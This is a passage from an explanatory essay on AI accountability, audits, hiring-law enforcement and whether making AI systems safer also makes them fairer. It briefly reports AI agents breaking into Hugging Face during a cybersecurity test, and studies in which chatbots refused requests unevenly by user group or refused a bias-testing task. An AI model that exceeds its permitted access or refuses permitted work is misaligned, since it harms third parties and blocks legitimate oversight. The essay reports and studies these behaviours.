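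Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are a stronger test. In 2024 they ran three online surveys with 10,800 people in total, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single style, so that differences in wording would not affect the answers. All participants then rated the risks of AI.

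The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first survey, they also slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was in the second survey, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the difference disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with 4,800 new participants. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

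This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias. It does not extend to the effects of years of news coverage, or to the decisions of politicians and funders. In a University of Zurich summary, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

Silva and Oduro's figures add some evidence about researchers. While safety was growing, ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. But at the machine learning and language conferences alone, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Both fields could grow because the total number of accepted papers had almost tripled.

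Money and staff are harder to share than public concern. An institute with a fixed budget has to divide staff time between bioweapons and bias, and the British government has announced its choice. But if total funding and staff can grow, critics have less reason to blame talk of extinction for the neglect of bias, and defenders of the narrow view have less reason to fear that a broader definition of safety would take resources from research on catastrophe.

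## The view that accountability comes first

The company that built a system or the organisation that uses it usually has to show that the system is safe and fair. Some lawyers, social scientists and campaigners conclude that accountability has to come first. The strong form of their view is that nobody should believe a claim of fairness or safety until an outsider can demand the evidence and act on it.

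### What a claim is worth if nobody can check it

The company that sold the hospital its patient-flagging model could truthfully advertise that the model misses about one urgent patient in ten. The company chose that measure, ran the test and holds the data. A competitor whose model works equally well for groups A and B could advertise the same figure, so the figure does not help a buyer tell the two models apart.

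Some invented numbers show how accountability could change this. Suppose half of all such models work equally well for every group, and every company says that its model does. A buyer who hears the claim should still put the chance that it is true at 50%. Now suppose a regulator can demand records and punish false claims, and that this deters four-fifths of the companies with unequal models from making the claim. Out of 100 companies, 50 make it truthfully and 10 falsely:

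50 / (50 + 10) ≈ 83%

The models have not changed, but the claim is more believable because making it falsely is now risky. This applies even to companies that the regulator never inspects.

The argument still leaves room to believe some claims that have no regulator behind them. Outsiders can sometimes test a system, as Latanya Sweeney did with online advertisements, and their results can be good evidence even if the company owes them no explanation. But many systems are closed to outsiders. The hospital's patients, for example, cannot test its model. Even ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS relied on a legal right to demand evidence, because it got the scores through a public records request.

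### The hospital and its forum

If a health inspectorate were the hospital's forum, the accountability relation that Bovens describes would have these parts:

| Part of the relation | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Actor | The hospital that uses the model |
| Forum | The health inspectorate |
| Duty to explain | The hospital must report the miss rate for each group and justify the gap |
| Questions | Inspectors can ask how many patients like those in group B were in the training data |
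| Judgement | Inspectors can find the gap unacceptable, even if the contract allows it |
| Consequences | Inspectors can order changes or stop the hospital using the model |

Leaving out any part gives the hospital a way to avoid scrutiny. If it reports voluntarily, it can stop after a bad month. If nobody can ask questions, it can report only the overall miss rate of 10.5%. If the inspectors cannot pass judgement, the hospital can point out that its contract allows the model to miss 12%. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they need not be fines. An ombudsman with no power to punish may still obtain redress for a victim.

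The hospital may have to answer to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". A court would apply the law, a medical tribunal would apply professional standards, and a patients' group might ask about issues that neither covers. An inspectorate concerned with total harm might tell the hospital to reduce misses in group A, while a civil rights agency might tell it to close the gap. Accountability therefore does not settle the dispute between safety and justice, but it can give the decision to a body with the authority to make it, as Lazar's "who" standard requires.

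Forums also face the problem of "many hands", one of Nissenbaum's barriers. Bovens describes four ways to deal with it: a forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, hold its head responsible, hold any member responsible for what the group did, or judge each person by their own contribution. Judging individuals is the fairest to them, but the inspectors would have to work out who approved the training data, who chose the cutoff and who ignored an early warning. Holding the hospital responsible is quicker. But much of the evidence belongs to the company that built the model, so the inspectors would need power over the company too.

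Bovens gives three reasons for holding public bodies to account: to let citizens control them, to prevent abuses of power, and to help them learn from mistakes. These aims can conflict. Severe penalties may deter a hospital from abusing its position but also discourage nurses from reporting the patients the model missed.

### Why raising trust is the wrong aim

Companies and governments often say they want the public to trust AI. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives reasons to reject this aim. People decide for themselves whether to trust someone, and trust is good for them only if the other party is trustworthy, meaning honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. The financier Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him with billions of dollars while he was running a fraud. More trust would have helped parents who mistrusted the vaccine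 against measles, mumps and rubella and exposed their children to measles, but it would also have led more people to lose money to Madoff.

If a publicity campaign persuaded patients in group B to trust the hospital's model, the model would still miss a fifth of their urgent cases, and the patients might be less likely to insist on seeing a doctor. A better aim is for people to trust the model only as much as is warranted. This is close to what the National Science and Technology Council called justified confidence.

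Trust is easy to measure with a poll, but trustworthiness is hard to measure because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are doing. O'Neill wants systems of accountability to give professionals a reason to behave well and everyone else evidence they can use. A system can fail at either. Medical consent forms, for example, may protect a doctor from liability, but they do little to help patients judge the doctor because many patients cannot understand them.

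O'Neill also observes that reported trust fell in the decades when accountability grew, and takes this as a sign that something is wrong with accountability as a remedy. Her earlier work weakens this evidence. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she argued that polls record what people say, and that people keep using services they claim not to trust. A fall in trust can also be the right response to better information. For example, a good audit of the hospital's model would make patients in group B trust it less.

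### Audits inside a company

A company can audit its own system before anyone uses it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out a five-stage process for such audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They illustrated it with two imaginary products, a tool that predicts child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile.

In the *scoping* stage, the auditors find out what the product is for and which of the company's principles apply to it. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's likely social effects, and look at what happened with similar products elsewhere, but they barely examine the system itself.

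In the *mapping* stage, they record who built each part and interview the engineers. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences. A false alarm from the child abuse tool could break up a family, and a miss could leave a child in danger. The smile detector's failures would mainly affect people who smile less or differently, including some autistic people.

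In *artifact collection*, the auditors gather the documents that the engineers should have written. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended use and how well it works for different groups, and a datasheet, which explains where the data came from. If a document is missing, the auditors may be able to make the engineers write it, or may write it themselves.

In the *testing* stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks on their list. They rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the *reflection* stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix the problems. They put all the documents in a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct the decisions. The company might release the smile detector after retraining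 it on more varied faces, but cancel the child abuse screening tool.

Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that companies usually hide from outsiders, and they can act before the product hurts anyone. An auditor at the hospital's supplier could have counted how many patients in the training data were like those in group B before the sale.

Internal auditors work for the organisation they are judging, and Raji and colleagues warn that their audits could become "simply acts of reputation management". The auditors measure the product against the company's own principles, and the process includes no rule for which products to audit or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. They report to the company's own leadership, which can read the report and release the product anyway. Raji and colleagues accept that internal audits are one part of a larger system of checks,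 even in industries where they work well.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must pay an independent auditor to test it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. For tools that select applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

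impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of white applicants, the highest rate of any group, and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Local Law 144 requires only the calculation and sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others.

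*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also leave it to the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for apparently letting auditors combine data from different jobs and even different employers.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate / men's rate |
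|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 120 of 200 (60%) | 168 of 400 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Job Y | 80 of 800 (10%) | 42 of 600 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Both | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 1.05 |

Women do much worse than men in each job, but slightly better in the combined data, because more of them applied for the job that is easier to get. An audit of the combined data would report a ratio of 1 for women and 0.95 for men, so the employer would appear to have no problem.

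In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether an applicant could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had published audits and 13 had published notices for applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit when another using identical software does not, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

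Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers may have withheld other low ratios. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, and the tools may have been as even-handed as the published ratios suggest. But employers had a reason to hide low ratios. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

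The study took place only a few months after the law came into force, and its sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates. Later evidence also suggests that few audits are public. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every audit that was public as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff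 found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), adds that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

Local Law 144 has some features of accountability, but it is weak on most parts of Bovens's definition. Employers largely decide whether the law's duties apply to them, applicants cannot sue under it, and the city fines employers only for failing to audit or disclose, not for bias that an audit finds. The Comptroller's review is a better example of accountability. The Comptroller's office, which has the power to question the department, looked at the same documents and found many more problems than the department had. The department agreed to most of the office's recommendations.

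The department has since become tougher in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes a department with more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who developed an aggressive approach to enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Neither change stops employers from deciding for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers them.

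### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have imposed broader duties on developers and users of AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Both would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most users would also have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and tell the state attorney general if they discovered discrimination. People would have had the right to know about the system, get reasons for a decision against them, correct wrong data and appeal.

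The legislature postponed the Act's start date from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the Act with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, so the original duties never applied. In broad terms, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the yearly assessments, but keeps notices, reasons for adverse decisions, correction of data and human review.

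The remaining duties mostly help people question their own cases. A rejected applicant may learn that a tool used the wrong salary and have the decision reviewed, but will not learn from one case that the tool rejects twice as many people in some group. Citron had found the same weakness in individual hearings. Organisations would have had to look for such patterns in the yearly assessments, which the attorney general could have asked to see. Other discrimination laws still apply in Colorado, but someone has to suspect a pattern before using them.

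The European Union's AI Act treats fairness and safety together. Its stated purposes include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, one of which is freedom from discrimination. The developer of a "high-risk" system, such as one used for recruitment or the triage of emergency patients, must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and these rights in a single process. If the hospital's model were high-risk, its developer would have to consider both the 42 missed patients and the gap between the groups.

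The Act also provides for forums. Developers must keep technical documentation, which public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain. If these bodies cannot tell from the documents whether someone has violated those rights, they can ask for tests of the system. Developers must also report serious incidents, including deaths, injuries and breaches of fundamental rights law. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. However, before selling most high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, developers can assess their own compliance, and the Act sets no maximum gap between groups.

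The EU's duties for high-risk AI now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* gives the original start date of 2 August 2026, which EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone. Bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU's combined approach to fairness and safety therefore has very little enforcement history.

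### Two lawsuits

Courts have all the powers in Bovens's model. They can make a company answer questions, hand over documents and pay. Two cases in California, one about hiring and one about a cyber-attack, show how different the evidence can be for claims that a system is unfair and claims that it is unsafe.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and received no offers. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and it argued that the employers made the hiring decisions. But in July 2024 a federal judge allowed disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim.

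On that disparate impact claim, the applicants have to identify a practice and show that it put older people at a significant disadvantage. The defence can try to prove that the practice relied on a reasonable factor other than age. One person's rejections are weak evidence of such a pattern, so the applicants need the scores and outcomes of many people, which Workday and its customers hold. US courts let each side demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery. Private plaintiffs can use it even as the federal government moves away from disparate impact.

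In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

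The break-in is already public, so California can show that something went wrong without statistics about thousands of people. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. To support its allegation, the state needs evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen and what precautions it took. Hugging Face's records can help show how the agents got in, but the evidence about earlier warnings and rejected safeguards is likely to be in OpenAI's test results and internal messages.

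In both cases the people bringing the claim have to prove it, largely from the other side's records. Mobley needs records that reveal a pattern across many decisions, and could be left without evidence if a developer kept only average error rates. California needs records of what a company knew before one event, which might not exist if the company didn't document its safety discussions. This is a good reason for laws to require record-keeping before anyone has complained. Lawsuits are also slow. Mobley sued in February 2023, and the court didn't let other applicants join until more than two years later.

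### Rituals, powerless disclosure and missing standards

Audits can become rituals that take up time without improving anything. O'Neill's 2002 lectures describe British schools, hospitals and universities that had to meet targets chosen because they were easy to measure. Schools had a reason to pick easier exams, and hospitals to favour treatments that shortened waiting lists fastest, even if other patients had greater medical need. If inspectors judged the hospital's model only by its miss rates, the hospital could flag all 10,000 patients. Both miss rates would fall to zero, but nurses could no longer use the flags to decide whom to see first.

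O'Neill's answer is "more intelligent accountability", which supports professionals' real work and gives the public evidence it can understand. An inspector who can ask questions will soon notice that the hospital has flagged everyone, but one who only checks a number may miss it. Raji and colleagues similarly recommend asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, because engineers may just tick boxes on a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

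Critics also doubt that disclosure changes much unless someone has the power to act on it. New York's experience supports them, since even the students who found an audit found it too poorly explained to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Defenders of the accountability view can correctly reply that disclosure alone was never accountability in Bovens's sense. But they should not dismiss every failure as a lack of real accountability, and they also need cases in which forums with full powers made systems fairer or safer.

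Evidence of accountability's effect is hard to find. Raji and colleagues point to commercial aviation, which at the time had about one accident for every two million flights. They credit this record to manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators together, so the figure does not isolate the effect of accountability. O'Neill wanted more research on whether particular systems of accountability make people more trustworthy, but acknowledged that it would be difficult.

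The forum may itself need checking. New York's department was supposed to watch employers, but it took the Comptroller to discover how little it was finding. O'Neill thinks this problem has no complete solution, because every chain of checks ends with someone people have to trust. A second check can still be worthwhile, as the Comptroller's was.

For people worried about catastrophe, the main weakness of this view is that actors usually explain themselves after the event, and a big enough disaster might leave nobody to question. Bovens's partial reply is that people change their behaviour when they expect to have to explain it. This works only if they care about the forum's penalties and believe it will still exist. Preventing an irreversible disaster would therefore require a body that can demand evidence before a company builds or releases a system, and can refuse permission.

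The most serious difficulty is that a forum needs a standard to judge by. An inspector who demands the hospital's records will find miss rates of 10% and 20%, and still has to decide whether that gap is unfair and whether 42 misses are too many. In this respect, accountability cannot come before fairness and safety, because it depends on some idea of both. But a forum does not need a complete theory of either to start work. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court did not define fairness before asking the employer to justify its tests. The hospital's inspectors could likewise first ask why the model misses twice as large a share of urgent patients in group B, and then decide how large a gap to tolerate after hearing the answer.

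## Whether making a system safer also makes it fairer

The hospital's inspectors want the model to miss fewer urgent patients and to have a smaller gap between groups A and B, and they need to know whether one change could achieve both. People who treat fairness as part of safety tend to expect that it could, while people who treat fairness as a matter of justice expect the two aims to conflict at some point. To compare the evidence, we can call a system safer if it makes fewer harmful errors in total, and fairer if its error rates for different groups are closer together.

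| Change to the model | Missed in A (of 380) | Missed in B (of 20) | Total missed | Miss rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 4 | 42 | 10% and 20% |
| Catch two more patients in B | 38 | 2 | 40 | 10% and 10% |
| Catch four more patients in A | 34 | 4 | 38 | 9% and 20% |
| Miss 38 more patients in A | 76 | 4 | 80 | 20% and 20% |

Catching two more patients in group B makes the model both safer and fairer. Catching four more in group A leaves the fewest missed patients overall but widens the gap between the groups. Missing 38 more in group A removes the gap, but only by making group A worse off. All three results are possible, so whether making a model safer also makes it fairer depends on why it makes errors and what its developers change.

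### Predicting illness instead of cost

The clearest case of one change improving both safety and fairness involves an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45% for it.

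At the cutoff for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's cost, which it did about equally well for both races. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of cost therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including trouble getting to a clinic, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

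To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
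| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, and the selected patients also accounted for more of the illness. For a programme meant to reach the sickest people, the new label was both safer and fairer. An insurer that only wanted to find the most expensive patients would consider it worse, because the top 3% accounted for less of the cost. Whether fairness and safety improved together therefore depends on choosing the right harm to measure.

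In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues also found a much bigger rise in the share of Black patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance, so the 46.5% measures the size of the disparity and does not predict what a better label would achieve.

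When Obermeyer and colleagues told the developer about the problem, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients from across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Human review raised the share of Black patients in the programme much less than choosing patients by predicted illness would have. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

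### Which pedestrians a car fails to see

A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill them, so a difference in detection rates between groups is both a fairness problem and a safety problem. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that leading detectors were clearly worse at detecting children than adults.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues labelled many of the people in 8,311 street photographs by sex and as adults or children, then tested eight newer detectors on the photographs. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The average gaps between men and women (1.2 percentage points) and between light- and dark-skinned people (0.4 points) were small and not statistically significant. Three detectors did have a significant gap by skin tone, but they missed light-skinned people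 more often. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) also reports generally small gaps for a more recent detector, YOLO11, and slightly better results for darker skin, although it used general photographs instead of driving scenes.

The results for individual detectors complicate the idea that a safer detector will also be fairer.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points | Children's rate / adults' rate |
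|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |

If a carmaker replaced CSP with Cascade R-CNN, its cars would miss about half as many children, but the gap between the miss rates for children and adults would grow. The ratio of those rates would quadruple, so the safer detector would count as far less fair under a limit on the ratio, such as Varshney and Alemzadeh's 5/4, though few parents would choose CSP for that reason.

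Li and colleagues think detectors may miss children more often mainly because children are small and take up fewer pixels. If so, a detector that is better at noticing small figures would help children most. But from CSP to Cascade R-CNN, the miss rate fell by 33 points for adults and only 24 for children.

The detectors performed worse for everyone in the dark, and some gaps between groups widened. They missed about 17% of both men and women by day, but 33% of men and 37% of women at night. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the common belief that making a system fairer must make it perform worse, since both fairness and performance were better in good light. Whether the disparity between children and adults grew at night depends on the measure. The difference in miss rates rose from 22 to 25 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.7 because the adults' miss rate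 had doubled.

In a larger test, the safest detector was also the fairest. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities and compared miss rates across poses. The detectors tended to miss people standing with their legs together or seen from the side. The side view matters because it is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest gaps between poses.

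Group size helps to explain why the most accurate detector had small gaps between poses but a large gap between ages. A group's misses cannot exceed everyone's misses, so:

group's miss rate ≤ overall miss rate / group's share of all pedestrians

Making a system safer overall protects large groups almost automatically, but it doesn't guarantee that small groups are protected. At one setting, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of all pedestrians. People seen from the side made up 31% of the total, so even if they accounted for every miss, their miss rate would be only about 18%. Children were only about 3% of the people whom Li and colleagues labelled by age, so a detector could miss every child and still have an overall miss rate of 6%. The hospital has the same problem with group B, which contains 5% of the urgent patients.

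After detecting pedestrians, a self-driving car must decide how to respond to them. Some developers want general language models to help with these decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models would stop for all pedestrians equally. They cite US research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. A long wait can also be dangerous, since impatient people take more risks.

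Yoldas and colleagues prepared written descriptions of 3,157 real scenes in which someone was about to cross the road. They added a detail about the pedestrian, such as sex, religion or disability, and asked each model whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped 92% of the time when the text did not mention the pedestrian's sex, 61% of the time for a woman and 10% of the time for someone paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped 95% of the time for paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of the time for every other description of disability. GPT-4o, a much larger model, stopped almost every time, and its few significant differences were tiny.

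These results fit the idea that a safer system has less room to be unfair, because a car that nearly always stops cannot have a large gap, although a car that never stopped would have no gap either. In a separate test with photographs, the model LLaVA-NeXT typically selected stopping only about 1% of the time, even in scenes where it had labelled the pedestrian as needing the car to stop.

Hiding personal details from a model does not always improve both fairness and safety. It would have helped with Qwen-3, but Mistral, another small model, stopped slightly less often when the text left out the pedestrian's sex. All these tests used text or single photographs, and mostly small models, so they give reason for caution about using language models as drivers but do not measure what cars do on the road.

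### Safety measures that work against some groups

Some safety measures make a system less fair. One is **adversarial training**, which protects a model from hostile inputs. An attacker can make a model mislabel a picture by changing it slightly, often in ways people can't see. In adversarial training, developers add such altered pictures to the model's training data.

In "To be Robust or to be Fair" (2021), Han Xu and colleagues found that this protection was very uneven. One adversarially trained model recognised 93% of ordinary pictures of cars and 67% of pictures that an attacker had altered. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. The training data contained as many cats as cars, and the disparity was less severe in models with ordinary training.

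A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model scores pictures of cars and cats, and labels a picture a cat if its score is above a cutoff. Car scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 1. Cat scores average +2, with a standard deviation of 2 because cats vary more in appearance. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and cars and cats are equally common, a cutoff of about −0.34 gives the fewest errors. Now suppose an attacker can push any score 1 point in the wrong direction. The averages become −1 and +1, and the best cutoff moves to about 0.24.

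| | Cars mislabelled | Cats mislabelled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cutoff, ordinary pictures | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| New cutoff, ordinary pictures | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Original cutoff, under attack | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| New cutoff, under attack | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The new cutoff makes the model safer under attack, on average, but worse at recognizing cats. Those errors aren't unfair to anyone, so a result like Xu and colleagues' matters for fairness only if the harder class contains more people from some group. This could happen in a medical model, for example, if a disease looks more varied in one group than in another.

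Filters for toxic language can be directly unfair to speakers of a particular dialect. In "The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined datasets used to train these filters, in which people had labelled posts as offensive or harmless. Posts with features of African American English tended to be rated more toxic. Filters trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or if its author identified as African American. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was in.

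Making a filter like this stricter would catch more abuse but also silence more people who had done nothing wrong. Better labels could make it both more accurate and fairer, as a better label did for the care algorithm. The conflict between safety and fairness therefore comes partly from poor data, and a developer who measured only the total abuse caught might never notice that conflict.

Training a language model to avoid offensive statements can leave prejudice in place while making it harder to see. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in "AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (2024), gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speaker. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them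 and sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models' answers were much more positive. Training with human feedback had reduced the prejudice that models expressed openly, but not their prejudice against the dialect.

In "Aligned but Blind", Lihao Sun and colleagues (2025) found that training models to behave well made them appear unbiased when asked direct questions but increased their bias in word association tasks. When a word such as "black" could refer to either a colour or a race, the trained models were less likely to represent race in their early internal computations. The researchers suggest that this keeps the models' safeguards from being triggered. As part of the solution, they proposed making the models more aware of race.

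Safeguards can also treat users differently. In "ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans" (2024), Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra gave GPT-3.5 invented biographies of its users along with their requests. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information if the user seemed to be young, female or Asian American. GPT-3.5 is now old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

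The most recent paper Silva and Oduro found on harm from safety measures is from 2025 and is about alignment training, so the problem continued after the first generation of filters.

A refusal can also prevent a fairness test. Yoldas and colleagues needed each model to guess a pedestrian's ethnicity and other traits from a photograph, so that they could compare its driving decisions between groups. GPT-4o refused, so they had to leave it out of that test. The refusal may protect people's privacy, but it also meant that nobody could use this method to check the model for bias. Developers could give auditors a version without the restriction, or auditors could use photographs that people have already labelled.

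### Equal because everyone is worse off

Levelling down would make the hospital's model fairer, in the sense that the gap would be smaller, by making it less safe. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that the way developers usually enforce fairness naturally leads to levelling down, even if no developer intends it.

A requirement that two groups have equal miss rates does not specify what the rate should be. Rates of 10% and 10% satisfy it, and so do 20% and 20%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. The way to close a gap that loses the least accuracy is to change the decisions about which the model is least certain, and some of those are in the group with the lower miss rate.

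Suppose the hospital's model would have to flag 30 more people in group B to catch two more urgent patients. That would remove two misses but add 28 false alarms, for 26 more errors in all. The model could instead stop flagging the 190 patients in group A with the least certain predictions, 38 of whom are urgent. That would add 38 misses but remove 152 false alarms, for 114 fewer errors. Software that counts every error equally would level down by taking the second option, and the developer could report that the model had become both fairer and more accurate.

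Mittelstadt and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by running sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They used FairLearn to enforce three kinds of equality on a standard dataset. Each time, results improved for the worse-off group and worsened for the better-off group. An example from IBM's toolkit, using German credit data, had the same effect. They also cite work on image recognition by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups by lowering the average share of true cases caught in every group.

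This is good evidence that levelling down is easy to cause by accident, but it does not show how many systems in use have been levelled down. Mittelstadt and colleagues tested a few examples, and for FairLearn they first made the model more complex so that it could treat the groups differently. The number is hard to estimate from published results because researchers often report only the gap between groups. A hospital that reports cutting its gap from ten points to zero could be missing 40 patients or 80.

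Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that gaps are useful as warnings but object to using them as the target. They propose minimum rates instead, which they call "levelling up". The hospital could require its model to catch at least 90% of urgent patients in every group. The model already does this for group A, so making it worse for A would not help meet the requirement. The hospital would have to find the two extra patients in group B and accept the 28 false alarms.

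### When to expect each result

Fixing a fault is most likely to improve both safety and fairness when the fault causes harm overall and affects some group more than others. The care algorithm's label was such a fault, and poor detection at night seems to be another. Collecting more data on a neglected group should usually improve both as well. The improvement will be easiest to see if the developer measures the harm itself, such as untreated illness, instead of a convenient substitute.

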